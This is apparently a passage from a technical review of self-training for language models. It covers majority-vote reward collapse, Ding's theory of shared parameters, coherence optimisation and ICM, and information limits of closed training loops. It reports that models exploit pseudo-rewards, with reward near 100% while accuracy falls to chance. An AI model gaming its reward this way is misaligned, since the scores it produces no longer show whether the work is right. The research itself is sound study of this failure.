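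A separate experiment trained on 25 problems one at a time. Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three problems, and on the other 22 it strengthened the answer the model already preferred. The early gains on test problems therefore seem to depend on effects that carry over from one problem to another, as in the account by Wilson and colleagues.

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. The study drew sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained on each set for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model exploited the reward with 512 or more. Across three random draws, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. Training was stable with 32 problems even though the model saw each one 600 times, compared with about once with 16,384.

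This stability makes the method more attractive for test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer. Training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on them and on a second competition without a collapse. A more extreme test used 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet scores on both competitions improved. The improvement can't have come from information in those labels. The study suggests that small training sets change the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

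Reward accuracy did not collapse in every model tested, although the study calls collapse inevitable. It collapsed by step 40 with Llama-3.1-8B and was near zero by step 200 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout with a Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

These differences led to a diagnostic called the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy first drops below 1%. Across seven models from three families, the models that collapsed later also gained more from reinforcement learning with correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven diagnostic runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. According to the study, the diagnostic needs no correct answers, but its definition requires them, because reward accuracy compares the pseudo-rewards with the true ones. Seven models are also too few to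 separate the starting model's effect from its family's.

### Why many problems can end with one answer

The convergence theorem for majority voting treats each problem separately, so it predicts that the model will end up giving each problem's initial majority answer. It doesn't explain why the number of problems matters or why the most extreme form of collapse occurs, in which a model gives the same answer to every problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* observed this form of collapse.

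In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes both to parameters that the problems share. In the paper's model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and p is the probability of +. The logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is zero when the two are equally likely. Training draws three answers and rewards those that agree with the majority.

A sampled + earns the reward if at least one of the other two answers is also +, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)². For a sampled −, the probability is 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1. The policy gradient multiplies it by p(1 − p), so the average push on the logit, which Ding calls the drift, is

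F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The drift is zero at p = ½, positive above it and negative below it, so training pushes the model toward the answer it already favours on each problem. The push is strongest at a logit of ±1.317, where the favoured answer has a probability of 79%, and weakens as p approaches 0 or 1. For a problem where the model favours +, raising the logit therefore strengthens the push toward + until the logit reaches 1.317, and weakens it after that.

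Now let N problems share a parameter v, so that the logit of problem i is u_i + λv. The parameter u_i affects only that problem, and the coupling λ measures how strongly v affects all of them. In a language model, v could stand for a preferred number or a habit of formatting. With learning rate η, the average dynamics are

dz_i/dt = (η/N)·F(z_i) + ηλ²·⟨F⟩,

where ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all problems. Each u_i receives 1/N of the training signal, while v receives the signal from every problem.

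Suppose half the problems start at a logit of a and half at −a. Their drifts cancel, and v does not move. But random sampling will eventually shift all the logits slightly, say by w toward +. The average drift is then

½[F(a + w) − F(a − w)] ≈ F′(a)·w.

If a is below 1.317, the slope F′(a) is positive and the shift grows. The problems that favour + now have a larger effect on v than those that favour −, so v moves further toward +. If a is above 1.317, the slope is negative and the shift dies out.

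Collapse therefore depends on a race. While the problems are uncertain, the shift grows at a rate that does not depend on N. Meanwhile, each problem becomes more confident at a rate proportional to 1/N, and the growth stops once the logits pass 1.317. More problems give the shift more time. Dividing its growth rate by the speed at which a increases gives d(ln w)/da = λ²N·F′(a)/F(a). By the time a reaches 1.317, the logarithm of the shift has therefore increased by

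Λ = λ²N · ln(F_max/F(a)),

where F_max = 0.0962 is the drift at 1.317 and a is the initial logit. If Λ is large enough, the shift overturns the preferences of the problems on one side, and all problems end with the same answer.

Take a coupling of λ = 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, which gives the favoured answer a probability of 62%. The initial drift is 0.0576, and ln(0.0962/0.0576) is 0.514. In Ding's simulations, collapse becomes likely at a critical Λ of about 2.6, when the shift has grown roughly thirteenfold. The critical number of problems is then

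2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506.

Simulations with these values gave 536. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Smaller sets mostly kept their initial accuracy.

| Coupling λ | Initial probability of the favoured answer | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62% | 2,023 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 506 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 126 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 191 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 4,530 |
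| 0.1 | above 79% | none |

The value of 2.6 comes from the simulations, so the closeness of 506 to 536 is not independent support for the theory. Better support comes from twelve sweeps in which Ding varied the coupling and the initial confidence. The critical number of problems ranged from 60 to 8,740, but the critical Λ stayed between 2.1 and 3.6. When every problem started above the range of instability, no answer changed, even in much longer training.

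The theory fits the general pattern in the language-model experiments, including the tendency of less certain base models to collapse sooner. The critical number of 506 is also consistent with the experiments' threshold, which lies between 128 and 512 problems. But this may be a coincidence, because nobody has measured λ in those models, and doubling λ would divide the critical number by four.

More votes help in the simulations, but only moderately. With GRPO training, increasing the votes per problem from three to 16 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557. Generalisation can help more. If training on one problem also makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the others, the problems leave the unstable range sooner. With λ = 0.1, setting the strength of this protective coupling, μ, to 0.03 raises the critical number from 506 to about 930. When μ is above about 0.044,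 no number of problems causes collapse.

Freezing the pseudo-labels removes the instability from this model, by a short calculation that goes beyond Ding's analysis. If each problem's label stays at its initial majority answer, the push toward the label is p(1 − p), with p now the probability of the labelled answer. This push weakens as the model grows more confident. A common shift toward + therefore weakens the push from problems labelled + and strengthens the push from those labelled −, which moves the logits back. This agrees with the greater stability of fixed labels in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

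### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding also tested the theory in 924 training runs with a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network takes six digits and outputs whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Brief training with correct labels first brought its accuracy to 82–92%, depending on the version. Training then continued by majority vote, without labels.

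One version of the network had almost no shared direction. It scored the six digits, scored them again with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the second score from the first, so any change that raised both scores equally cancelled out. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared parameter back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes collapse in this task, because the rest of the network stayed almost the same.

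The ordinary network collapsed more often when there were more problems and when answers were less certain. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. In collapsed runs, accuracy on new inputs fell from 82% to 50% because the network gave the same answer to every input.

The theory predicted individual thresholds much less well. Before training, Ding measured how strongly an update on one problem affected the others and used these measurements in his simulation. The average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed. For each combination of network and number of problems, he also checked whether the simulation correctly predicted if at least half the runs would collapse. It was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even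 though its predicted growth was almost zero.

The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk. A run that collapsed had a higher predicted risk than one that didn't about 87% of the time, although much of this success came from identifying the networks with no shared direction. Part of the error arose because the couplings changed during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first epoch. The couplings in the ordinary networks changed much less, so this does not explain why the most confident of those networks collapsed more often than predicted. Ding did not test pretrained language models, which probably have far more shared directions.

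Even in the small network, an attempted remedy failed because of such additional directions. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. Seven of eight runs without this reward ended with nearly the same answer to every problem, while none of the 24 runs with a reward weight of at least 0.5, the value predicted by the theory, did so. But accuracy still fell to about 50%, because the network had learned a different rule that divided the inputs evenly between + and − but was almost unrelated to their sums.

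## Coherence: choosing answers that support one another

Majority votes and log-probabilities score responses to one question at a time. But answers to different questions can also support or contradict each other, which gives a model another way to correct itself. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as a search for the set of answers, one to each question, with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model. Sharpening is a search for the most likely response to a single prompt, and this method treats all the answers together as that one response.

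The coherence of a set of answers is the logarithm of its joint probability:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

We can compute χ with a language model by putting the earlier answers in the prompt as examples, or fine-tuning the model on them, and then reading off the probability of the next answer. For a true joint distribution, χ doesn't depend on the order of the questions. This is only approximately true for language models, and nobody has bounded the error. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) uses "coherence" to mean something closer to input consistency.

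### Burgers and fries

In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the two questions are which sauce to use for burgers and which for fries. The prior gives these joint probabilities:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Choosing mayo for both foods has a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, while choosing mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries has a coherence of log₂ 0.175 = −2.51. Yet mayo is not the most popular choice for either food. Its probability is 0.30 for each, compared with 0.35 for mustard on burgers and 0.35 for ketchup on fries.

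Suppose the table shows how common each pair of choices is, and we have to guess a random person's choices. Guessing mayo with both foods gets both choices right 30% of the time, while guessing mustard with ketchup does so only 17.5% of the time. But if we count each food separately, mayo is right 30% of the time, and mustard and ketchup are each right 35% of the time. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of individual questions answered correctly. By that measure, the most coherent pair, mayo with both, is less accurate than mustard with ketchup, even though the prior is exactly right.

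### Searching one answer at a time

With many questions, there are too many possible sets of answers to compare them all, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard method from statistics. It starts from any set of answers and picks a question at random. It takes the model's probabilities for the possible answers to that question, given all the other current answers, raises them to a power β, and rescales them to sum to 1. It then draws a new answer from these adjusted probabilities and repeats the process with another question.

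Their Theorem 4.2 states that, in the long run, the share of steps spent at each answer set approaches a value proportional to its joint probability raised to the power β. At these shares, the sampler moves equally often in each direction between any two sets that differ in one answer. The theorem requires that the sampler can get from any set to any other by changing one answer at a time. This condition fails in the table above, because a sampler that starts with mustard and ketchup never draws mayo.

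Replacing each zero with 0.001 and each 0.175 with 0.174 meets the condition, but the search can still be slow. With β = 1, the sampler takes about 700 steps on average to get from mustard and ketchup to mayo with both. Raising β to 4 increases the long-run share of mayo with both from 30% to 69%, but it also increases the average wait to 3.7 billion steps. To get from one pair to the other, the sampler has to pass through a very unlikely combination, and a higher β makes that combination even less likely.

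The theorem doesn't limit how long this can take. Qiu and colleagues call the method tractable because each step takes little compute and their experiments reached coherent sets in a feasible number of rounds. They don't claim that it finds the most coherent set in polynomial time.

### Short descriptions generalise

An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so a set of answers with coherence χ takes −χ bits to describe. Mayo with both takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Maximising coherence therefore means finding the answers with the shortest description under the prior.

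Suppose we also know the correct answers to N questions drawn at random from the full set. Theorem 5.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer set satisfies

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the labelled ones| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂(e/δ)) / (2N)).

There are so many possible sets that some will fit the labels by luck. The bound allows for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure among the sets in proportion to their prior probabilities, so coherent sets get tighter guarantees.

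The bound is demanding because the description covers every question. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 labels, the answers must average less than about 0.1 bits each for the bound to rule anything out, which corresponds to a typical probability of 93% for each answer, given the earlier ones. A bound of 10 percentage points requires less than 0.001 bits per answer, or a probability above 99.9%.

### What Theorem 5.5 proves

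The bound suggests a way to choose answers: maximise the accuracy on the labelled questions minus the right-hand side of the inequality. Theorem 5.5 asks which prior P is best for this method. For any distribution Q over answer sets, the accuracy of the chosen set is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to smaller terms, at least

A_Q − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)).

Here L = log₂(e/δ), A_Q is the average accuracy of sets drawn from Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The published formula gives the entropy the wrong sign, as an identity in its own proof shows, but this doesn't affect the choice of prior. P appears only in the KL divergence, so the bound is highest when P is as close as possible to Q. If Q is the distribution that produces the correct answers, the best prior is the closest available approximation to Q. Qiu and colleagues argue that, for language, this is a pretrained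 model.

The theorem assumes that L is much larger than the number of bits in the description. For a 100-bit description, δ has to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is more certainty than anyone needs in practice. Under this condition, the prior also has little effect on the bound. With L = 1,000, N = 200,000 and H(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = 100, the first penalty is 10 percentage points and the penalty that depends on the prior is 1 point. The proof also requires the prior to be fixed before the labels are drawn, so a model already trained on those labels can't serve as the prior.

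A method that maximises a lower bound on accuracy may not maximise accuracy itself. Qiu and colleagues point out that one could subtract something from any valid bound and find a method that is "optimal" for the result. Even a tight worst-case bound may favour a method that does worse on typical problems. Qiu and colleagues have not compared coherence with other forms of regularisation in experiments.

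### What remains a conjecture

Theorem 5.5 includes a term for accuracy on labelled questions, but the practical methods maximise coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues explain this by the labels already contained in the prior. If B stands for the answers that the prior learned from and A for the new answers, then

log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A).

Since B is fixed, the most coherent A is the one with the smallest total on the right-hand side. It needs a short description and must also make the known answers predictable. Suppose one candidate takes 10 bits to describe, and the known answers then take another 5. A second candidate takes only 8 bits, but the known answers then take another 12. The first candidate is more coherent, with a total of 15 bits against 20.

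This identity holds exactly for any joint distribution. Conjecture 5.9 is that, for the right number of new questions, maximising coherence alone is asymptotically equivalent to the method with an explicit accuracy term. The argument for it is heuristic and assumes that the bits needed for the known answers are proportional to the number of errors on them, and that per-question averages converge as the number of questions grows.

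The conjecture also gives a formula for the right number of new questions per known one. If the known answers take 0.5 bits each, the error rate on them is 20%, and the new answers take 1 bit each, the formula gives about 1.6. In practice, Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and keeping the one with the highest accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM

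In debate, one copy of a model argues for a claim and another argues against it. If they take turns responding to each other's latest argument, the debate is Gibbs sampling with two questions: why the claim is correct and why it is incorrect.

Qiu and colleagues call this an exact match, but in their debate algorithm both sides revise at the same time, so each new argument responds to the opponent's previous one. In the long run, the two current arguments become independent. In the sauce example with β = 1, simultaneous revision would pair mayo with a different sauce 42% of the time, although such pairs have almost no probability under the prior.

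Simple bootstrapping answers the questions one after another, with all earlier answers in the prompt. At β = 1, this draws a set from the prior's joint distribution, so it returns mayo with both 30% of the time. For β near 1, the mismatch with the target distribution is at most proportional to |β − 1|. This result doesn't cover the large values of β needed to search for the most coherent set.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels a set of claims as true or false. The score for a set of labels is their mutual predictability (the sum of each label's log-probability given all the others) minus a penalty for contradictions. The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the most likely label given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It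 keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if it falls. The model then trains on the finished labels.

Mutual predictability differs from coherence because it lets every answer support every other. Mayo with both scores 0, since each choice makes the other certain, and mustard with ketchup scores −2. If the probability of mayo with both falls to 0.01 and that of each of the four alternatives rises to 0.2475, the coherence of mayo with both drops to −6.6, far below −2.0 for each alternative, but the mutual predictability scores stay the same. ICM's score can therefore favour answers that strongly support one another but are very unlikely as a set. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to agree approximately when there are many questions and some of the answers already predict the rest.

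Wen and colleagues compared Llama 3 models fine-tuned on ICM labels with models fine-tuned on labels from outside. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Task | ICM labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Identifying true answers in TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |
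| Identifying which of two bloggers is male | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

They also used ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model.

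When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the pretrained model connected this preference with a poem's quality. The search also has a degenerate solution in which every claim gets the same label. On Alpaca, it almost always reached this solution unless the score penalised contradictions.

Much of ICM's success may come from simpler causes. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a model examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Bootstrapping with a check for contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. On TruthfulQA, however, the contradiction check used the correct labels to group answers, so some label information leaked into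 the result. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

### The GSM8K experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested Gibbs sampling on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each run used 100 GSM8K questions and lasted 40 rounds. To save computation, each round kept a random subset of the current answers as examples in the prompt and resampled the rest.

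In early trials of this small experiment, optimizing for coherence alone sometimes made the model collapse into a narrow range of answers, and results varied widely between runs. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers using the initial prompt instead of the current one, which anchored the sampler to its starting point.

With the best setting, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy peaked at 45.9% on average, but identifying each run's best round requires the correct answers. The model's published score, obtained with different prompts, is 44.4%, so the experiment may have recovered ability that the initial prompt did not bring out.

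In a second experiment with the same model, accuracy on 200 questions that never appeared in the prompts rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, depending on the setting, so the improvement was not limited to the questions being resampled. On the resampled questions, accuracy reached 44.9%, compared with 35.6% at the same setting in the first experiment. These two results differ by about ten times the standard error of either, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

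### Reflective equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues compare a highly coherent set of answers to what the philosopher John Rawls called a reflective equilibrium, which people reach by moving back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. In the coherence theory, principles and judgments are both answers to questions, and each revision draws a new answer to one question in light of the other answers. Suppose a model's answers include the principle that breaking a promise is always wrong and the judgment that one may break a promise to take an injured stranger to hospital. The sampler can change either, and the model's other answers affect which is more likely to change.

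Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs in an equilibrium may support one another in a circle. Qiu and colleagues link this disagreement to the difference between coherence, where each answer depends only on earlier ones, and ICM, where each depends on all the others. Circular support is a concern because two answers can make each other certain while the prior gives almost no reason to accept either, as in the example with a probability of 0.01.

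The search also leaves out part of human reflection, since people can revise their standards for what counts as support as well as their answers. The prior stays fixed, so resampling can change the answers but not the model's probabilities for which answers go together.

### Accurate about whose values?

Theorem 5.5 concerns accuracy, so it presupposes a source of correct answers. We know what that source is for arithmetic, but for value judgments someone first has to say what the answers should be accurate about.

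The standard could be people's actual opinions, in which case accuracy means agreement with a randomly chosen person. This makes the sauce example troubling when the questions are moral. If 30% of people hold one tightly connected moral view and the other 70% divide evenly among four combinations of answers, the most coherent set is the minority view, even though 70% of people reject its answer to each question.

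Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments. For all four models tested, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. On ETHICS, another benchmark, ICM did best on commonsense morality and worst on utilitarian comparisons, where its labels for Llama-3.1-8B were 60% accurate.

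"Accuracy" here means agreement with crowdsourced labels. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the benchmark's creators discarded cases without enough agreement. The experiments show that ICM can recover common judgments from a pretrained model, but they don't test whether those judgments are right or what ICM does when people disagree.

If there are moral facts that don't depend on opinion, the theorem could apply to them instead. The best prior would then be the one closest to those facts, and a model trained on human writing might be far from them. Qiu and colleagues suggest using an aligned model as the prior when the goal is value alignment, which leaves the choice of values to whoever aligned that model. They also warn that strong optimisation could turn even a small flaw in such a prior into an arbitrarily large departure from the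 intended values.

### Coherent and wrong

A set of answers can fit together perfectly and still be false. If someone records every distance on a map in miles but labels them all as kilometres, the distances still add up. Qiu and colleagues discuss this objection, using conspiracy theories as the example, and reply that the search starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of text, so falsehoods that conflict with that text have low coherence.

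They say that for this to work, the true set of answers must have higher coherence than the average set drawn from the prior. That isn't enough for the search to find the true set, which must be more coherent than every alternative. Suppose the true set has a probability of 0.1, a false one has 0.2, and 70 others have 0.01 each. The true set's coherence is −3.3, well above the average of −5.4, but the search would still choose the false set with probability 0.2 because it is the most coherent.

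Some evidence suggests that coherence can expose errors. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the wrong solutions higher log-probabilities than the honest ones. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions raised one another's probability. Wrong solutions optimised to fit together might be harder to catch.

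Another of their experiments shows that sharing a style can make answers more coherent. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly resampled its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis read like spiritual encouragement. Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

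Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods related to ICM on data with a prominent feature other than truth. They used bootstrapped prompts and several kinds of probe, which read a model's internal activity, but did not run ICM. With a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each GSM8K problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

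Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political value claims that have no agreed answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Every unsupervised method they tested was about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics.

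## What a closed loop cannot add, and what an outside check changes

Coherence search, like sharpening, can only rearrange what a model already holds. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, makes this limit precise. It concerns mutual information, I(X; Z), which is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X on average. If a procedure computes Z from data D and has no other access to X, then

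I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

The proof splits the information that D and Z together hold about X in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows D. It is zero because Z comes from D alone, so the chain rule gives I(X; D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z). The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

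Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. X is the target, such as the rule that decides which answers are correct. The model of round t, Z_t, generates data, and the next model trains on them. The next model then depends on X only through Z_t, so

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Li and colleagues call such a loop information-closed, meaning that it receives no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment, and no verdicts from a fixed verifier independent of the current model. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same inequality when the next model also starts from the current model's weights. The inequality holds for every training algorithm, provided that generation and training use no signal about the target beyond the current model and that any randomness is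 independent of the target. But it describes an average over possible targets. If only one target were possible, there would be no uncertainty to reduce, and the mutual information would be zero throughout.

When an outside signal S enters the loop, the bound becomes

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The added term is the information S gives about the target that the model does not already have. It can't exceed the number of bits in S. A yes/no verdict adds at most one bit, and a researcher who uses test accuracy to pick the best of 16 saved models adds at most four bits.

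### Losing information while gaining accuracy

Li and colleagues also conclude that, because finite sampling and imperfect training lose information, a closed loop's performance will degrade in practice. This does not follow, since accuracy can rise while information falls.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, all equally likely before we consult the model. The model correctly rules one out and gives the others probabilities of 60% and 40%. Over many such questions, these probabilities match how often each answer is correct. They then carry 0.61 bits of information about the answer, and a sampled response is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If sharpening makes the model always give its top answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the information falls to 0.21 bits because the output no longer shows which answer the model had ruled out. Information also fell in the earlier example,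 where sharpening raised accuracy from 37% to 70%.

A model can also have complete information and zero accuracy. If it answers every yes/no question wrongly, it still has one full bit of information about each answer, since reversing its answers would make them all correct. The inequality therefore does not rule out improvement in a closed loop or imply that accuracy will decline.

Declines need a more specific cause, such as sampling noise. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse a loop that draws N samples from a distribution and uses their frequencies as the next distribution. They measure diversity by the chance that two random draws differ. Each round multiplies this measure by 1 − 1/N on average, so with 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 rounds.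 If N stays fixed, the loop eventually produces only a single outcome, determined by chance.

A closed loop can also drift. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether responses met requirements it had to infer from the conversation, and repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts. The model accepted fewer responses after every iteration, and eventually almost none, although the responses never changed. Li and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and give no figures.

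An outside signal does not always prevent a decline. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, which checked answers against the correct ones, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. Wang and colleagues present this as a closed loop, but the use of correct answers made it open.

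### Information that takes work to reach

The inequality counts information as available even if nobody could extract it in a reasonable time. For example, a large number determines its factors, but finding them can take enormous computation. Zenil and colleagues therefore define accessible information as the most that any procedure can extract from the data within a given limit on computation.

In an example equivalent to theirs, a coin lies in one of 1,024 boxes. The row of boxes holds all 10 bits needed to locate it. A learner that can open b of the n boxes gains on average

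log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits. Opening 64 boxes gives 0.7 bits, opening half of them gives 5.5, and opening all but one gives the full 10. The row contains the same information throughout, and a larger budget only makes more of it accessible.

Sharpening uses computation to find responses that the base model's weights already determine. More computation can bring a closed loop closer to what those weights imply, but can't take it beyond that.

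### Which of the earlier loops are closed

To classify the methods, we can ask what enters after the first model exists.

| Method | What enters during training | Can information about the target rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling new inputs | Unlabelled inputs | Yes, if their structure is related to the labels |
| Self-distillation with the given labels mixed in | The original labels | Yes, but not beyond what the original data contain |
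| Sharpening on fixed prompts | Nothing | No |
| Self-rewards or majority votes on fixed questions | Nothing | No |
| Coherence search on fixed questions | Sometimes a rule against contradictions | Only through that rule |
| Training on answers that pass an outside check | Verdicts | Yes |

In the two-Gaussian loop, the inputs determine the best boundary except for one bit of information, which side is positive. In the setting of Ben-David and colleagues, the inputs give no information about the labels because nothing links the two.

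A frozen judge is a borderline case of an outside signal. Li and colleagues count it as one because it does not change with the model. If the judge is a copy of the base model, it can restore information that later rounds have lost, which may help explain why fixed pseudo-labels were more stable than constantly updated ones. But everything in that loop derives from the base model, so no later model can hold more information about the target than the base model did.

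### Training on answers that pass a check

The most common open loop keeps only the answers that an outside check accepts. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* treats each round as maximum-likelihood training on those answers. The current model answers n questions, a reward function scores the answers, and the next model is trained to maximise the average log-probability of the answers whose scores reach a threshold.

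With unlimited data, the next model would give each accepted answer its old probability divided by the total probability of all accepted answers. If the check also accepted exactly the correct answers, one round would make the model perfect. Real models improve more slowly. In the theory, this is because the number of accepted answers is limited.

Let V_t be the model's accuracy in round t. Apart from a small correction for sampling luck, the theorem guarantees with high probability that

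V_{t+1} ≥ 1 − γ − k/√V_t.

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does much worse than its average. k grows with the size of the model class and shrinks as 1/√n. The square root of V_t appears because a model with accuracy V_t produces about nV_t accepted answers, and the bound on training error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. A more accurate model therefore produces more training data, which allows the next model to improve further.

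With γ = 0 and k = 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy rises from a starting accuracy of 10% to 37%, 67%, 76% and then 77%, where it settles. From 4% it falls to zero, and from 90% it falls to 79%. The guaranteed accuracy rises only if the starting accuracy is between about 4% and 77%. Four times as many questions would halve k and widen this range to 1% to 89%.

The paper interprets the upper end as an inherent limit on self-improvement, but accuracy could keep rising after its lower bound stops. The numbers also hold only for a small model class. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, reaching k = 0.2 could take about two billion questions. The paper argues that fine-tuning effectively chooses from a much smaller set of models.

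The experiments used a few thousand questions, and the results broadly match the predicted pattern. The figures are accuracy in percent before training and after three rounds. The DeepMind Mathematics questions came from the easy split of nine topics.

| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.0 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.1 → 5.6 | 37.0 → 54.4 |
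| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.4 → 13.6 | 55.9 → 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 96.7 |

Accuracy fell slightly when it started very low or very high, and rose when it started in between. More data also helped. Qwen3-8B dropped to 23.5% with 600 GSM8K questions per round but reached 30.7% with 2,400. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raised this to 32.9%, because more of the hard questions then produced an accepted answer.

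The GSM8K starting scores are strangely low. Wang and colleagues measured 89% for the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the setup probably left much of the models' ability unused. Some of the gains may come from recovering that ability.

### Easy questions first

If harder questions yield fewer accepted answers, it may help to begin with easier ones. *A Task-Centric Theory* compares two schedules with the same number of questions per round. One uses the easiest level in the first round and moves up a level each time, while the other always draws from an equal mixture of levels. The theorem gives conditions under which the easy-to-hard schedule has the higher guaranteed accuracy on the mixture:

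- The starting accuracy must be within a suitable range.
- Each round must have enough questions. As their number falls toward a critical value, the range of starting accuracies for which the schedule provably helps shrinks sharply.
- The difficulty must rise by moderate steps. If the levels are almost equally hard, their order hardly matters, and if the steps are too large, the model gets too few accepted answers at the next level.
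- The size of these steps must not vary much from one model to another.

The last condition assumes much of what a curriculum is supposed to achieve. Suppose accuracy on the easiest level is always between 1.15 and 1.32 times accuracy on the next. A model that reaches 80% on the easiest level must then reach at least about 61% on the next, whether or not it has trained on that level. The theorem does not explain why skill would transfer this way. It also compares two lower bounds, so the schedule with the higher guarantee could still produce the worse model.

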